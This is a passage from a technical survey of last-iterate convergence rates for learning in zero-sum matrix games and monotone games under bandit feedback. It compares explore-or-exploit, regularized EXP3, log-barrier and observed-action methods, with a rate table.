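The first matching algorithm uses rare large shifts. In round t, both players explore with probability t^(−p/(2 + p)), playing one round of EXP3-IX and updating it. In all other rounds, they play the average of their EXP3-IX strategies so far and do not update EXP3-IX.

For p = 2, the probability of exploring in round t is 1/√t. By round 10,000 the players have explored about 200 times, and their chance of exploring in that round is 1%. In general, they have explored about t^(2/(2 + p)) times after t rounds, so the average has a gap of order t^(−1/(2 + p)). The exploring rounds contribute a term of the same order to the p-th root of the p-th moment.

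Both players must explore in the same rounds. They can arrange this by sharing one random number between 0 and 1 before the game starts. Each player adds up the exploration probabilities so far, starting from the shared number, and explores whenever the total passes an integer. The lower bound still holds when players share randomness this way, and the algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors, so the exponent in the bound is correct.

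It is less useful as a way to play. The players still have to compute an average in almost every round, which many people hope to avoid by using the last iterate. The exploration probabilities sum to infinity, so rounds with a large gap keep occurring, though they become rare. The proved constant is also so large that, in a game with two actions per player, the bound on the root-mean-square gap falls below 1 only after about 10^14 rounds.

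### Regularized EXP3

The second algorithm works without averaging. It changes each player's loss by adding τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the player's strategy from the uniform strategy, which makes the game strongly monotone. In round t, each player raises all their probabilities to the power 1 − 2/(t + 1) and rescales them to sum to one, which pulls the strategy toward uniform. They then draw an action from this strategy and take an EXP3 step of size 2/(τ(t + 1)).

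One might expect the unbounded EXP3 estimates to ruin the convergence, since an action with probability x(a) can have a squared estimate of 1/x(a)². But the player draws that action only with probability x(a), and the error term for Hedge multiplies the squared estimate by x(a) again. On average each action contributes at most 1, however rarely the player uses it. If D_t is the expected divergence from the regularized equilibrium to the strategies before the pull, then

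D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − τη_t)D_t + ½η_t²(A + B),

and induction gives D_t ≤ 2(A + B)/(τ²t).

Play is therefore at a distance of order 1/(τ√T) from the regularized equilibrium, which has a gap of order τ in the original game. Setting τ to order T^(−1/4) balances these two errors, as for perturbed play with noisy gradients. With two actions per player, the bound on the root-mean-square gap is about 7.1/T^(1/4), which falls below 1 after 2,500 rounds and below 0.1 after 25 million.

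This guarantee holds only near a horizon T that the players choose in advance. In an earlier round t, the bound is of order T^(1/4)/√t. Fiegel and colleagues tried letting τ shrink during the run but could not prove convergence, because the entropy regularizer can make play too slow when an equilibrium strategy lies on the boundary. They instead restart the algorithm with longer and longer horizons. After each restart, the players continue to use the old run in most rounds and switch to the new one with increasing probability. This restores the anytime rate up to logarithmic factors, but the players again need a shared random number to switch together.

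### From T^(−1/8) to T^(−1/4) with high probability

A bound on the expected or mean-square gap still allows occasional bad rounds. A high-probability bound of the kind described here holds for every round of a run at once, except in a small fraction of runs. In 2023, Cai, Luo and two co-authors proved the first last-iterate rates for payoff-only feedback. Up to logarithmic factors, the rates are √d·T^(−1/8) with high probability and √d·T^(−1/6) in expectation, where d is the number of actions per player.

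Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) extend the approach to smooth monotone games with any number of players in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*. They prove a bound of order T^(−1/4) on the expected Bregman divergence, and a rate of T^(−1/6) when the losses are linear. Fiegel and colleagues point out that a Kullback–Leibler divergence of order T^(−1/4) generally guarantees only a gap of order T^(−1/8).

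In their 2025 work on playing the average, Cai and colleagues reached a gap of order d^(1/5)T^(−1/5) with high probability. We can recover the exponent by counting rounds. The players repeat each averaged profile for a whole phase to estimate its payoffs, and after s phases the average has a gap of order 1/s. Recovering the latest proposal's payoffs from these estimates multiplies the estimation error by s, so the error in phase s has to be of order s^(−3/2). To sample every action, the players must mix in uniform play with weight of order 1/s. Each action then has probability at least about 1/(sd), so reaching the required accuracy takes about ds⁴ rounds. The first s phases therefore take about ds⁵ rounds, and setting this equal to T gives a gap of order 1/s = (d/T)^(1/5).

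In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) obtained a rate of t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in every round with high probability, without a shared random number or a known horizon. They use mirror descent with the logarithmic barrier, −Σ log x(a), as both the regularizer and the perturbation. The step size is of order t^(−3/4) and the perturbation strength of order t^(−1/4), with an added logarithm.

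The barrier bounds the error in each round as well as on average. Its error term multiplies the squared estimate by x(a)², whereas entropy's multiplies it by x(a). An estimate of ℓ/x(a) therefore contributes at most 1 with the barrier but as much as 1/x(a) with entropy, which is large when a low-probability action is played.

As with noisy gradients, bounding the distance to the moving perturbed equilibrium gives no rate for these step sizes, so Fiegel and colleagues track the size of the perturbed gradient at the current profile. In a simplified Euclidean version, each step reduces the expected square of this size by a fraction of order 1/t, while noise adds a term of order t^(−3/2). The expected square is therefore of order t^(−1/2), which makes the perturbed gradient typically of order t^(−1/4). Removing the perturbation changes the gradient by only that order, so the original gradient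 is also of order t^(−1/4).

The new rate gets worse much faster as the number of actions, d, grows. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, derived a bound of order d²t^(−1/4) from the proof. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than d^(1/5)t^(−1/5) only after d³⁶ rounds, or about 70 billion for two actions and 10³⁶ for ten.

### General convex sets

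*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simplex with any compact convex set. The players also receive one number per round, but it is the exact payoff ⟨x, Ay⟩ of their chosen strategies. In a matrix game, this would be the expected payoff of two mixed strategies, which players don't see when they draw actions from those strategies.

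The method again plays averages and repeats them in phases. In about half the rounds of phase s, a player uses the current average. In the rest, they move a fraction λ = 1/s² of the way from it toward a randomly chosen test point. Subtracting 1 − λ times the first kind of payoff from the second and dividing by λ gives an estimate of the test point's payoff. The only noise comes from the opponent's own movements, which are also of size λ, so the noise remains of constant size after the division, even though the players stay close to the average.

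About s³ rounds are then enough for phase s, up to logarithms, compared with ds⁴ when the players have to draw actions. The first s phases take about s⁴ rounds, so with high probability the gap is of order T^(−1/4) times a polynomial in the dimensions. Maiti and colleagues stress that results for the two kinds of feedback can't be compared directly. The lower bound for matrix games relies on random losses, so it doesn't show that T^(−1/4) is the best possible rate here.

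### Seeing the opponent's actions

Players who also see which action the opponent drew can learn ε while the opponent is at equilibrium. In the two-by-two games, the first player can average the losses from playing top separately for left and right. When ε = 0.01, about 2,200 plays of top are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01, even if the opponent plays left and right with equal probability. Fiegel and colleagues noted in 2025 that such observations would allow a rate of T^(−1/2) if the players used every action often enough.

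That condition is hard to meet without playing badly. The obvious method is to estimate the matrix, compute its equilibrium and mix in uniform play with weight γ. If neither player uses its action in a given pair at equilibrium, they sample that pair only when both explore at once, so the probability of sampling it in a round is of order γ²/d². After t rounds the error in that entry is about d/(γ√t), and balancing this against the loss γ from exploring gives a rate of √d·t^(−1/4). Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this rate for the method in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*.

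Dropping actions that look bad, a standard remedy with a single player, can fail in a game. Hait and colleagues give this example, in which the entries are the row player's losses and ε is small and positive:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

If both players use their third action, the gap is 2ε. To learn this, they need to sample row 2 against column 3 and row 3 against column 2. Each of those profiles has a gap of 1 + ε, so players who discard profiles with large gaps can no longer measure the 2ε gap. A single player doesn't face this problem, because they can measure an action's value by playing it.

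Hait and colleagues divide play into epochs of doubling length, so the strategies change only about log₂ t times in t rounds. At the start of each epoch, both players estimate the matrix from the previous epoch, add a logarithmic barrier of strength γ for each player, and play the equilibrium of the resulting game. Each can compute this equilibrium alone because both have seen the same actions and payoffs.

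The first-order conditions of the regularized game give a useful inequality. For every row i and column j, the total that the players appear to gain by switching to them is at most

2dγ − γ/x(i) − γ/y(j).

A row that the player rarely uses must therefore look bad by a wide margin. The estimation error for that row is of order β/√x(i), where β is about 1/√t if we leave out the number of actions. This error also grows as x(i) shrinks, but more slowly than the margin, and

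β/√x(i) − γ/x(i) ≤ β²/(4γ).

With γ of order 1/√t, the right side is of order 1/√t however small x(i) is. However, the observations come from the previous epoch's strategies, so most of the technical work is in proving that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 16d from one epoch to the next. The final bound is d²/√t with high probability in every round, up to logarithmic factors.

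In simulations of two security games over ten million rounds, the method had consistently smaller gaps than the obvious exploration method and four algorithms that ignore the opponent's actions, including the explore-or-exploit and log-barrier rules. One game had 61 and 21 actions for the two players, and the other had 39 and 35.

Zhang improved the bound to √(d/t), up to logarithms. No method can improve on this order, because a game with identical columns is an ordinary bandit problem with d actions, for which it is optimal. The players play a weighted average of strategies proposed by an inner algorithm, whose updates depend on how its latest proposal would do against the opponent's latest proposal. Cai and colleagues had to recover this by subtracting two noisy estimates. A player who sees the opponent's action can reweight the observed payoff instead. If the opponent's average gives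 the drawn action probability 0.1 and their latest proposal gives it 0.2, the player doubles the payoff.

Very large weights would again make the estimates noisy. When a proposal differs greatly from current play, Zhang's method therefore gives it less influence on the average and lowers its probabilities for the actions that cause the difference. Each phase of the method halves the guaranteed gap. The final strategy of one phase stays in the average during the next, which keeps the gap small while the players look for a better strategy.

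Reaching a gap of 0.1 with ten actions takes about 1,000 rounds at the new rate and about a million at the rate of Hait and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the constants in Zhang's algorithm are large. With two actions and 95% confidence, its first phase, which lowers the guaranteed gap from 2 to 1, takes at least 4.8 million rounds.

The table collects the rates for matrix games with sampled actions, without constants or logarithms.

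| Source | Rate for the gap | Type of guarantee | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | √d·t^(−1/8) | High probability | None |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | √d·t^(−1/6) | Expectation | None |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | d^(1/5)t^(−1/5) | High probability | None |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, explore or exploit | √d·t^(−1/3) | Expectation | Shared random number |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, explore or exploit | √d·t^(−1/4) | Root mean square | Shared random number |
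| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, regularized EXP3 | (d/T)^(1/4) | Root mean square | Known horizon |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | d²t^(−1/4) | High probability | None |
| Hait and colleagues, 2026 | d²t^(−1/2) | High probability | Opponent's actions |
| Zhang, 2026 | √(d/t) | High probability | Opponent's actions |

Seeing the opponent's actions also helps a player who faces an arbitrary opponent instead of another learner. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) measures how far a player's total earnings fall short of T times the value of the game. This shortfall is at most log²T times a game-dependent constant if the player sees the opponent's actions, but must grow like √T in some two-by-two games if the player doesn't. The player uses the observations to notice when the opponent favours some actions, and exploits this to make up for what it loses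 while learning the payoffs.

### One payoff per round in strongly monotone games

In a Cournot market, a firm chooses a quantity and sees the profit from exactly that quantity. It can estimate its marginal profit by making small random changes. With one strategy variable, the player shifts x by δ in a random direction z = ±1, observes the loss ℓ, and uses ℓz/δ as the gradient estimate. On average this equals

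(ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x − δ))/(2δ),

which is close to the derivative when δ is small. In n dimensions the player moves in a random direction on the unit sphere, and the estimate is n times as large.

Smaller shifts make the estimate less biased but noisier, with a variance of order n²/δ². If the game is strongly monotone and we ignore constraints, this noise leaves a squared error of order n²/(tδ²) when the gradient steps have length 1/(μt). The shifts and the bias add an error of order δ². These two errors balance when δ² is n/√t, so the expected squared distance between the strategies played and equilibrium is of order n/√T.

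*Bandit learning in concave N-person games* proves that play converges with probability one under this feedback in strictly monotone games, and gives a bound of T^(−1/3) on the expected squared distance to equilibrium in strongly monotone ones. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* improves the bound to n/√T, up to logarithms. Its algorithm draws the shifts from an ellipsoid that flattens near the boundary, so players can explore without leaving their strategy sets. Shamir proved in 2013 that no method can beat this order, even with a single player.

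One reason matrix games are harder than strongly monotone games is that their losses have no curvature. Random losses do not explain the difference, since the comparison of rates by Dong and colleagues lists the same T^(−1/2) for strongly monotone games with noisy payoffs. In both settings, the players may have to stay about T^(−1/4) away from equilibrium to keep learning. At an interior equilibrium of a strongly monotone game, the losses are flat to first order, so a displacement of that size raises them only by the order of its square, T^(−1/2). In a matrix game the losses are linear, so the duality gap is of the same order as the displacement.

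The other reason is that a player in the two-by-two games above can't always find its equilibrium mix from its own losses, whereas a firm can find its best output from its own marginal profit, even if its rivals have stopped changing theirs. The first player's equilibrium mix is the one that makes the second player indifferent. Once the second player mixes equally, the first player's losses are the same for every mix, so it can no longer use them to identify that equilibrium mix.
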